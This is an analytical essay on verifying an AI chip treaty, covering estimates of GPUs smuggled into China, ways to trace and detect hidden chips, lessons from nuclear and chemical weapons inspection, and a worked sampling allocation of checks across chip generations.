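Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, measured by 8-bit performance, into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Even the low figure is about seven times the size of a 40,000-H100 cluster, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a month. The trade's existence is no longer seriously disputed. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive acknowledged it to senators on December 3.

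Epoch AI blended two calculations. The diversion calculation starts outside China, with a database of alleged cases from indictments and news reports. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nine-tenths of that capacity comes from the cases of Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI's median guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that 25 percent of smuggling becomes public, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. At 25 percent, the cases would imply 1.1 million H100-equivalents if all the allegations were taken at face value. The calculation's median is only 530,000 because it allows for false allegations and for chips that were diverted but never reached China.

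The resale calculation multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, with most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result is 700,000, with an even wider range.

The evidence on Megaspeed has weakened since Epoch AI published its estimate. NVIDIA's audit in late 2025 found 86,000 of the at least 136,000 chips the company had imported, and Epoch AI modeled the missing 50,000 as anywhere from none to all diverted. NVIDIA later said it had identified "substantially" all of them at other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Without this case, the alleged total falls by about 40 percent, to 171,000 H100-equivalents. But Grunewald also cites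 a report, from two unnamed people, that about 240,000 banned chips moved into China through a group of Chinese companies. Epoch AI may already count some of these.

Other estimates are lower but well within Epoch AI's range. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS covered 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025.

| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
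| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale calculation from CNAS. All three could share the same mistake about how much a typical dealer sells.

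C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, produced much smaller numbers by counting only chips that documents mention explicitly. It found 56 restricted chips in about six months of contracts from Chinese universities and research institutes, and 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth a total of $13.4 million. At $25,000 per H100, the price in one of Epoch AI's cases, those shipments would hold about 540 chips. The two counts together are little more than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, so they are a minimum. They suggest that an inspectorate relying on public documents alone would find few of the smuggled chips.

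China might still declare smuggled chips. Buying and selling them is legal there, and a government that joined a treaty could order owners to report them. The report would be hard to check, though, because foreign sales records would place many of these chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Inspectors would find a shortage in one country without knowing how large a surplus to expect in another.

### Which generations went missing

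Epoch AI thinks Hoppers made up about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 and A100s the rest, while CNAS put the Hopper share at 67 percent. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes a roughly even split between Hopper and Blackwell. Applying those shares to its chip counts gives an approximate breakdown that adds up to slightly less than the published total.

| Generation | Chips smuggled, 2024 | Chips smuggled, 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years | Share of the generation's recorded sales |
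|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | 29,000 | few | 9,000 | 3% |
| Hopper | 140,000 | 140,000 | 280,000 | 5% |
| Blackwell | few | 140,000 | 320,000 | 4% |

Hopper and Blackwell chips make up nearly all of the smuggled capacity, so inspectors who assumed that hidden chips are mostly old would be looking for the wrong hardware.

The A100 figure is the least reliable in the table. Epoch AI's A100 cases cover fewer than 500 chips, and 400 of those come from one prosecution in Florida. Fortune (2026) reports that those 400 went to China between October 2024 and January 2025, more than four years after the A100's launch. Applying the CNAS share to CNAS's own total would give about 45,000 A100s for 2024. Epoch AI's model also starts in 2024, so it omits chips smuggled in the first 15 months of the export controls, when the A100 was more attractive to buyers than it is now.

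Legal sales probably account for more of this generation's untraced chips than smuggling does. Epoch AI thinks Chinese customers bought 10 to 20 percent of the A100s sold before the controls began in October 2022. If NVIDIA had sold about 1.25 million by then, as Epoch AI's figures for 2022 and earlier roughly imply, Chinese customers legally acquired 125,000 to 250,000. Nobody had to record where those chips went afterward.

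### From owners to addresses

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's ownership data to examine how many of the world's AI chips an outsider can trace. It reports that Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

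These figures are H100-equivalents, though Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25 percent of the world total, so the total is about 20 million. The Chinese figure could not be a count of chips, because NVIDIA sold about 1.5 million H20s in China alone. The error is easy to miss because the number of chips sold is also about 20 million.

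The unit matters because Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and they use this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents would be 440,000 B200s or 3.2 million A100s, which is probably more A100s than NVIDIA ever made.

Most of the untraced stock is unlikely to be hidden. About a quarter of NVIDIA's computing power belongs to owners that Epoch AI has not broken down in full, and it thinks smaller cloud companies may own most of that. An opening declaration would presumably identify those companies. Epoch AI also assumes that smuggled chips did not pass through NVIDIA's largest customers. If that assumption and its median estimate of smuggled chips are right, those chips make up about a fifth of the 3.36 million.

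An inspector who knows who owns a chip still does not know where to find it. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten don't divide the untraced part by generation, but the data are poorest for the oldest chips. Epoch AI warns that its coverage is weaker before 2023. At the end of 2022, the cloud company CoreWeave had 17,000 chips, a mix of A100s and less powerful cards. Epoch AI left them out because it could not tell how many there were of each type and thought CoreWeave had probably retired many of them. Most owners of old chips have never published even a total, as CoreWeave did.

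### Why the search is mainly an opening task

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips under control and finding hidden ones. They argue that if inspectors control new chips well, they need to search for hidden ones only when a country enters the agreement. Every new chip would then go from the factory to a monitored site, so the hidden stock could not grow.

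They consider this achievable because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed at one of these plants, governments could halt production there.

After the opening declaration, the hidden stock would shrink as inspectors found some chips and others wore out. If chips last five years on average, as Epoch AI assumes, 16 percent of those sold in mid-2024 would still work at the end of 2030, as would 37 percent of those sold in mid-2025. Hidden Hoppers would therefore remain a concern for several years, and hidden Blackwells for about a year longer.

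"Only at agreement entry" is a little too strong, however. Entry sets the number of chips that inspectors have to look for, but they could not find them all in the first months. Chips could also go missing in transit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this becomes a greater concern as better training methods reduce the number needed for a violation. An inspectorate would need most of its searchers at the start and a smaller team for years afterward.

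### Reconstructing past sales

How hard a chip is to trace depends mainly on whether it was made before factory tracking started, and only indirectly on its generation. If a treaty began in 2027, inspectors could follow most Rubins from the factory, but they would have to reconstruct the sales of A100s, Hoppers and nearly all Blackwells. A B200 sold in 2025 would be easier to trace than an A100 sold in 2021 because its first buyer is more likely to still have it, and the seller is more likely to still have the paperwork.

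Reconstructing chip purchases from public records takes a lot of reading. In 2024, C4ADS went through more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents to identify 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analyzed over 3,800 military and government records and traced a network of 374 companies. The procurement notices often name the products, including A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s, but some describe a server without revealing that it contains American chips.

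A single contract may cover only a few chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists four A100s bought by a state research institute and a university's tender for two A800s. Such purchases are far below any threshold for a covered cluster, and C4ADS found that restricted chips are often part of large orders for many different products. The older chips also keep changing hands. According to WireScreen, the company that published Costello's report, Tsinghua University awarded contracts for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026. The original invoice for one of those A100s may therefore not show inspectors where the chip is now.

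Repair shops offer another source of evidence. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen Chinese firms that fix mostly H100s, along with A100s and other chips. NVIDIA cannot legally service restricted chips in China, so their owners have to go elsewhere. One firm repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and another can handle up to 200. People in the trade say that a chip generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, which allows a rough estimate:

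chips served = repairs per year × years between repairs

At full capacity, the two firms would repair 8,400 chips a year and serve a stock of about 17,000 to 42,000, and the other shops would add to this. This method cannot distinguish smuggled chips from A100s bought legally before the ban, and neither firm gave a count by model. Inspectors with access to repair records could count repairs by model, which would be especially useful for the A100, since older chips break down more often. Repairs also keep old chips working longer than sales-based estimates assume.

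### What satellites can and cannot find

If records don't show where chips went, inspectors have to look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

The argument that smaller sites are harder to spot depends mainly on cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large chiller plant or rows of cooling towers, which would look odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 needs equipment like that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container and uses the kind of air conditioner found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. There are also more candidates at smaller sizes. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide are above 10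 megawatts, compared with between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The main test of this was Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their line depends on this single open analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out an owner successfully hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

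In the example country, satellites would probably reveal a single data center holding 10,000 B200s or 60,000 A100s. They would not reliably reveal the same A100s split across 20 sites of 3,000, each equivalent to about 950 H100s, and would be almost useless if the chips were split across 600 sites of 100.

### Older chips need more electricity

Older chips use more power for the same computing performance, which helps inspectors in this search. At rated power, an A100 uses about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent and an H100 uses 700. A B200 uses about 440 if its limit is 1,000 watts, or 530 at the 1,200 watts Epoch AI assumes.

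The load at the electricity meter is much higher because servers and cooling also need power. Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates this load for groups of chips near MIRI's cluster limit. An eight-chip H100 server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts and typically runs at about 80 percent of that, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip. Cooling adds 60 percent, so 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American households.

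Parshall's figures cover Hopper and Blackwell. The A100 row below is an extrapolation that assumes servers and cooling multiply the chips' rated power by 2.3, as they do for the H100. The last column applies the same loads to the 30-day training run described earlier, at 16 bits and 50 percent utilization.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Load at the meter | Load of a site that completes 10^24 FLOP in 30 days |
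|---|---|---|---|
| 51 A100s | 16 | about 47 kW | 2.3 MW |
| 16 H100s | 16 | 26 kW | 1.3 MW |
| One air-cooled server with 8 B200s | 18 | 18 kW | 0.8 MW |
| Two liquid-cooled servers with 8 GB200 chips | 18 | 15 kW | 0.6 MW |

A secret run on A100s would therefore need about three times as much electricity as one on B200s, or about six times as much if the violator could train the B200s' model at 8 bits. By these figures, 10 megawatts supports about 10,000 H100-equivalents of B200s but only 3,400 of A100s, so satellites could find A100 sites with about a third of the computing capacity of the smallest B200 sites they could find.

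The advantage applies more to a whole training run than to each small site. MIRI's memory limit allows only 16 A100s in an unregistered cluster, which would draw about 15 kilowatts, slightly less than one B200 server. But a violator would need many more such clusters, and each gives inspectors another chance to find something.

Parshall argues that utilities could detect loads this small. About 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, so the amount of power alone does not identify a data center. The pattern of use is more revealing, since a training cluster runs around the clock and most businesses use less power at night. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load that steady. Utilities have done similar searches. Sacramento's utility identified customers averaging more than 3.8 kilowatts. British Columbia's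 utility compared the power it sent with the power it billed to find cannabis growers, whose sites Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The British Columbia utility cut electricity theft by more than 80 percent.

Clusters that share a meter with a larger business are harder to find. In many of Parshall's scenarios, inspectors would need about 30,000 site visits a year in the United States, about as many as the country's workplace safety agency makes. An international inspectorate with 100 visits could not make that many, so the work would fall to national authorities. Utility data would then be most useful against private owners who evade their own government, and much less useful against a government that controls the utilities and is cheating.

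Inspectors could also make a cruder check using national power figures, without access to meters. Grunewald notes that the servers reportedly sent to one Bangkok company in the Super Micro case would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. Inspectors could similarly compare any country's declared chips with its data center capacity. The check would be most sensitive for old chips, which need more power for the same computing performance. 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 290 megawatts as A100s but only about 100 as B200s.

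## Nuclear and chemical inspectors: effort graded by danger

Once inspectors have a register of chips, they must decide how many to check and how often. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have made similar decisions for decades, because the materials and factories they check vary greatly in danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into bombs, and it had agreements with 191 countries in mid-2025 (IAEA, 2025). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the IAEA's work at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors.

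### Nuclear material: how much and how soon

The IAEA measures danger in "significant quantities". Its current glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium, that is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For low-enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a violator would have to enrich the uranium further before using it in a bomb.

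The IAEA also estimates how quickly a violator could turn each material into weapon components. The timeliness goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary, which set how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, roughly follow those estimates.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
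| Unused highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A violator with plutonium metal could finish weapon components well within the one-month detection goal, so the goals are a compromise between safety and the cost of visits. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces them to provisional guidelines from 1977. The IAEA may use longer goals in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

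Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how many items to check on a visit and the timeliness goal to decide how often to visit. The equivalents in a chip treaty could be the number of chips of a given generation needed to complete a forbidden run and the time the run would take.

### How many containers to open

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container, so they check a random sample. A 1982 IAEA manual gives its size as

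n = N × (1 − b^(x/M))

N is the number of containers in a group, x is the amount of material in each, M is the amount whose loss inspectors must catch, and b is the chance they accept of missing that loss. To take M, a violator has to empty at least M/x containers. If inspectors check a fraction f of the group, their chance of missing every empty container is about (1 − f)^(M/x). Setting that equal to b and solving for f gives the formula.

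The manual works through a fuel plant with 360 containers of powder, each holding 0.375 kg of plutonium. To collect 8 kg, a violator must empty 22 of them. If inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of missing this, then

n = 360 × (1 − 0.05^(0.375/8)) = 47.2

and they check 48 containers, or 13 percent.

The IAEA's current version of the formula rounds M/x up to a whole number, and the agency commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent. For the same plant, the current version gives these samples:

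| Chance of catching the loss of 8 kg | Containers to check, out of 360 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 90% | 36 |
| 95% | 46 |

Sampling a dozen containers gives an even chance of detection, but a 90 percent chance requires three times as many. The formula is a close approximation. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that its result exceeds the exact sample size by at most three.

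The manual's other example is 12,000 items of low-enriched uranium, each containing 20 kg of uranium. Here M is 1,500 kg, which would contain 75 kg of uranium-235 at 5 percent enrichment. The formula gives a sample of 470 items. Inspectors therefore check 4 percent of the uranium items, compared with 13 percent of the plutonium items, but that is almost ten times as many items.

When each item holds only a small part of M, the formula reduces to

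n ≈ (N × x ÷ M) × ln(1/b)

The part in brackets is the group's total stock, measured in units of M. The plutonium containers hold 17 of these units and the uranium items hold 160, which is why the samples differ. Dividing chip visits in proportion to computing capacity follows the same principle.

A violator gains nothing by taking smaller amounts from several groups. Suppose a violator takes half of the 8 kg from each of two stores, and inspectors have sampled both by the formula. The chance of missing each half is the square root of 0.05, or 22 percent, so the chance of missing both is still 5 percent. Baker and colleagues worried that small violations along several routes could add up to a large one. This kind of sampling catches such a combination, and it would work equally well if someone diverted chips from several generations. The manual also models the problem as a game in which the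 violator picks the best places to steal from and the inspector anticipates this. The resulting sample sizes are almost the same.

The formula assumes that all items are the same size. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that this assumption is generally false to some extent, so inspectors have to sort items into groups or adjust the sample. They would have to do the same in a hall with both A100s and B200s.

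The formula also assumes that the violator empties each container completely. Someone could instead take a fifth of the contents of many containers, which a crude check might miss. For the uranium items, the manual therefore prescribes measuring 96 of them with a more precise instrument. That is enough because the violator would have to tamper with 375 items instead of 75. Similarly, a chip owner could leave every chip in place but use each one for forbidden work a fifth of the time, and counting the chips would not reveal this.

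### Limits on inspectors' time

Nuclear agreements also cap the time inspectors can spend at a site. The caps use another unit, the effective kilogram. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, while uranium enriched to at least 1 percent counts as its weight in kilograms times the square of its enrichment. A tonne of uranium is therefore 2.5 effective kilograms at 5 percent enrichment but 810 at 90 percent.

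A site with no more than 5 effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. For larger plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the cap is

maximum person-days a year = 30 × √(effective kilograms)

but never less than 450. A plant with 400 kg of plutonium can receive up to 600 person-days of inspection, and one with 1,600 kg up to 1,200. Four times as much plutonium only doubles the cap, so the smaller plant can get twice as much attention per kilogram. A similar cap in a chip treaty would move effort toward smaller sites, where many of the A100s probably are.

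### Planning for a whole country

The IAEA's rules for individual facilities originally took little account of differences between countries. Under criteria it developed between 1988 and 1995, the type of facility and the material in it determined the inspections. The IAEA assumed that any country might already have the means to turn diverted material into a bomb.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts how nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections. A chip inspectorate that visited only registered data centers would repeat that mistake.

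The IAEA now plans for each country as a whole. Its analysts list the technically plausible routes by which the country could obtain one significant quantity. One route might be to divert spent fuel from a declared reactor, extract the plutonium at a declared plant and turn it into metal at a secret site. The analysts then set targets for detecting steps along each route.

The IAEA also weighs six factors, including the country's nuclear industry, the quality of its own accounting and how well it cooperates. If the agency has concluded that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, inspectors can do less at some of its facilities. By the end of 2019, the agency had plans for 131 countries, which held 97 percent of the nuclear material (measured in significant quantities) in all countries with comprehensive agreements (IAEA, 2020).

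Some members were uneasy about this change. *Lexical History of the State-level Concept* (2021) dates the open disagreement to 2012. Two years later, the IAEA took about 60 pages to answer members' questions in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). It promised that the new plans would create no new rights or obligations, and that it would use the same procedures for every country with the same type of agreement. It also said that most effort would still go to the sensitive stages of the nuclear fuel cycle. A chip inspectorate that visited one country's A100s more often than another's would need to justify the difference just as carefully.

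For the example country, a whole-country plan would treat the B200 halls, the scattered A100s and any unregistered chips as separate routes to the same forbidden run. It would also have to deal with borrowing, the IAEA's term for moving material between facilities so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA counters this by inspecting several facilities at the same time. Borrowing A100s, for example by showing the same 100 chips at two sites in one week, would be easier than borrowing newer chips, because A100s may not be able to prove their identity electronically.

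### Chemicals: three schedules and a large remainder

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains dangerous chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

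A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. A United Nations conference document describes these plants as capable of making chemical weapons or related materials.

The thresholds and limits in the table come from OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, and the notice periods from India's National Authority for the CWC (2024). Amounts are per year.

| Category | Owner must declare above | Inspectors may visit above | Limit on routine visits | Minimum notice |
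|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for defense work | Every declared facility | No fixed number; depends on risk | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 2 a year per site | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 2 a year per site, plus a national limit | 120 hours |
| Unscheduled | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 2 a year per site, plus a national limit | 120 hours |

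The declaration thresholds range from 100 grams to 200 tonnes, a factor of two million. Chip generations differ much less, with a Rubin about 13 times as fast as an A100 at 16 bits, and that gap would not justify differences in treatment nearly as large.

Inspectors under both regimes also give less warning where the danger is greater. Nuclear inspectors normally announce a routine visit at least 24 hours ahead for plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week ahead for other material. They can make some visits without notice. Inspectors under a chip treaty could likewise give less notice for newer chips, without adding visits. A violator who had diverted B200s would have to put back about a seventh as many chips before inspectors arrived as one who had diverted the same computing capacity in A100s.

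### Do the unscheduled plants get too few visits?

The national limit applies to Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants together. Each year, a country can receive at most three visits plus 5 percent of the number of such sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20 visits. A country with 100 sites can therefore receive at most 8 visits a year, or one per site every 12.5 years on average. A country with 1,000 sites reaches the maximum of 20, or one visit per site every 50 years on average.

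The OPCW has said that more inspections of plants without scheduled chemicals would improve its ability to verify compliance. The argument for more visits is that some of these plants could switch to making a weapon or its ingredients, and an owner who expects no inspection for decades has little reason to fear being caught. The argument against is that the treaty ranks these plants as the least dangerous and most of them make ordinary products. Visits also take time from inspectors and companies, and inspectors might use that time better at plants with scheduled chemicals.

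Members have also had trouble agreeing on which plants to visit. According to an OPCW presentation, when these inspections began in 2000, the OPCW drew a country at random, with equal odds for each, and then a plant within it. A plant in a country with 10 plants was therefore 100 times as likely to be drawn as one in a country with 1,000. From 2008 the OPCW selected plants directly, taking into account how many each country had and how relevant they were.

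A review conference also wanted inspections directed at more relevant plants (OPCW, 2011), and the OPCW revised its method again. It adopted both methods as interim measures until members could agree on a permanent one. OPCW (2023) still reported on the interim method's performance.

India's national authority lists 383 industry inspections up to June 2024, of which 217 appear to have been at unscheduled plants, the least dangerous category. In 2023, 15 of the country's 22 inspections were at such plants. The category gets most of the visits because it is so large, even though inspectors seldom visit any one plant. A chip treaty could have the same result if it covered hundreds of small A100 sites.

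### Old weapons must usually be unusable, not just old

The Convention also has a special rule for old chemical weapons, such as shells left over from the world wars. A weapon made before 1925 counts as old whatever its condition. Its owner must still declare it but can then dispose of it as toxic waste (OPCW, 2008). A weapon made between 1925 and 1946 counts as old only if it has decayed too badly to be used as a chemical weapon. The ordinary rules for destroying chemical weapons apply to those from that period that still work and to all weapons made after 1946.

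Under a chip treaty modeled on the middle rule, inspectors would keep checking an A100 until it no longer worked, however old it was. A fixed cutoff date like 1925 would be safe only for chip generations so slow or scarce that no violator could gather enough of them.

Someone also has to decide what counts as unusable. OPCW (2000) noted that the Convention provides no criteria for this and refers to separate guidelines. Inspectors could test a chip more easily than a corroded shell, by switching it on and running a calculation. But a chip that fails the test may be repairable, so it is safer to require certified destruction, as MIRI's draft does.

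### Where the comparison with chips fails

Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was decades ago, and the IAEA's 2001 and 2022 glossaries list the same significant quantities. But the number of chips needed to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 30 days has fallen from about 2,500 with A100s to about 190 with Rubins, at 16-bit precision and 50 percent utilization. Chip inspectors would therefore need a new significant quantity for every generation.

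Even those figures would go out of date as better training methods let the same chips produce more capable models. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the 1997 chemical inspection rules still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed. They expect AI inspectors to have to revise their rules continuously, since AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

Chips can also be reused. A violator who makes a bomb from plutonium can't put the plutonium back, so even a late inspection should find it missing. But a violator can divert chips for a forbidden run and return them before the next inspection, so occasional sampling is much weaker for chips than for plutonium. Inspectors would have to visit at intervals shorter than a run, or install instruments that record what the chips do between visits.

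Permitted use is also harder to tell from forbidden use with chips than with chemicals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. The contrast is weaker for some other chemicals, because Schedule 3 chemicals and plants that make unscheduled chemicals mostly serve civilian purposes. But a chemical inspector can test a sample for a banned substance, while a chip inspector would have to judge what a computation was for.

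People with that skill are expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate could probably afford only a few such engineers. It would do best to use them at the sites most likely to train frontier models, while less specialized staff could count A100s.

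Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Nuclear plants handle powders and liquids, so their records never match the measurements exactly, and inspectors have to judge whether a discrepancy is an error or a theft. At facilities that hold only separate items, the IAEA expects no discrepancy. Inspectors could hold chip owners to the same standard, but for A100s they would first need an accurate opening count.

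## A worked allocation, and how it changes when a new generation arrives

Once inspectors have an opening count, they can use the nuclear sampling formula to decide how many chips of each generation to check. No published study seems to have done this for AI chips, so the calculation below is original. It uses an invented stock of 1 million A100s, 2 million H100s and 2 million B200s. At 16-bit precision, an A100 counts as 0.315 H100-equivalents and a B200 as 2.275.

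Suppose inspectors want a 95 percent chance of noticing if someone diverts 10,000 H100-equivalents. A violator could get that much from 31,700 A100s, 10,000 H100s, 4,400 B200s or a mixture. To check a chip, an inspector picks it from the register at random and confirms that it is genuine and in its registered place. The formula becomes

checks = N × (1 − 0.05^(c/10,000))

where N is the number of chips in a generation and c is the capacity of each one in H100-equivalents.

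| Chip | Number | Total capacity (H100-equivalents) | Checks | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1 million | 315,000 | 94 | 1 in 10,600 |
| H100 | 2 million | 2,000,000 | 599 | 1 in 3,300 |
| B200 | 2 million | 4,550,000 | 1,363 | 1 in 1,500 |
| All | 5 million | 6,865,000 | 2,056 | 1 in 2,400 |

Inspectors would check each B200 about seven times as often as each A100, in line with the difference in speed. They would check only 2,056 of the 5 million chips. This fits the argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that random audits of a chip register would probably be enough, because a data center capable of frontier training needs so many chips. That proposal covers only state-of-the-art chips, but adding the A100s would take 94 more checks.

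### Why checks should follow capacity

As before, M is the size of the diversion and b is the accepted chance of missing it. Under the formula, inspectors have a b^(c/M) chance of missing any one diverted chip, where c is the chip's capacity. If a violator diverts d chips of one generation, the chance that inspectors miss all of them is about b^(d × c/M), where d × c is the total capacity taken from that generation.

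To get the chance of missing the whole diversion, multiply the results for all the generations. The exponents add up:

chance of missing everything = b^(total capacity diverted ÷ M) = b

The last step holds because the violator needs a total of M. The result no longer depends on the mix of chips, so the violator faces a 95 percent chance of detection whether it uses old chips, new chips or both.

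Each chip is a tiny part of M, so the short form of the sampling formula applies:

checks for a generation ≈ N × c × ln(1/b) ÷ M

N × c is the generation's total capacity, and the other terms are the same for every generation. The number of checks is therefore proportional to total capacity, at about three per 10,000 H100-equivalents.

No other division of the same 2,056 checks gives as strong a guarantee. If inspectors moved some checks from the H100s to the B200s, a violator who took only H100s would have more than a 5 percent chance of escaping detection.

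The manual behind the formula, IAEA (1982), tests this property on a uranium fuel plant with seven groups of material. Its three examples each remove 1,500 kg of uranium from the groups in a different mixture, and inspectors miss the loss 4.4, 4.9 and 4.3 percent of the time. These rates are slightly below the intended 5 percent because the manual rounds every sample size up. For the invented chip stock, the manual's separate game-theory method gives 2,055 checks, one fewer than the sampling formula.

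Later research on inspection games supports spreading the checks if each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of detection than the one before. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) found this in *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort*, which studied an inspector who divides fixed resources between two parties. If each extra unit adds more than the one before, they found that the inspector should instead choose one party at random and concentrate on it.

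Random chip checks have diminishing returns, since the first half of the 2,056 checks already gives a 78 percent chance of detection. Examining what a developer's chips are computing may not, because an inspector might learn nothing from an hour with the code and a lot from a month. For that work, it may be better to choose a few sites at random and study them thoroughly.

### The same checks under the other two rules

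Inspectors could instead give every chip the same chance of being checked, or start with the newest chips. The table shows the chance of catching a violator who takes all 10,000 H100-equivalents from one generation.

| Rule | Checks on A100s / H100s / B200s | Violator takes A100s | Violator takes H100s | Violator takes B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to capacity | 94 / 599 / 1,363 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
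| Same rate for every chip | 411 / 822 / 823 | Almost 100% | 98% | 84% |
| Newest first | 0 / 0 / 2,056 | 0% | 0% | 99% |

Under the newest-first rule, 31,700 A100s, or even all 1,000,000, could go missing without inspectors noticing. In exchange, inspectors gain four percentage points on the B200s, which is a very bad trade if the violator knows the rule.

Equal sampling is much safer, although it checks the A100s more than necessary and the B200s too little. Inspectors could raise its weakest figure to 95 percent by making about 3,400 checks, two-thirds more than under the capacity rule. Negotiators might accept the extra checks because they would no longer have to agree on how much a B200 counts.

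### How large a diversion to look for

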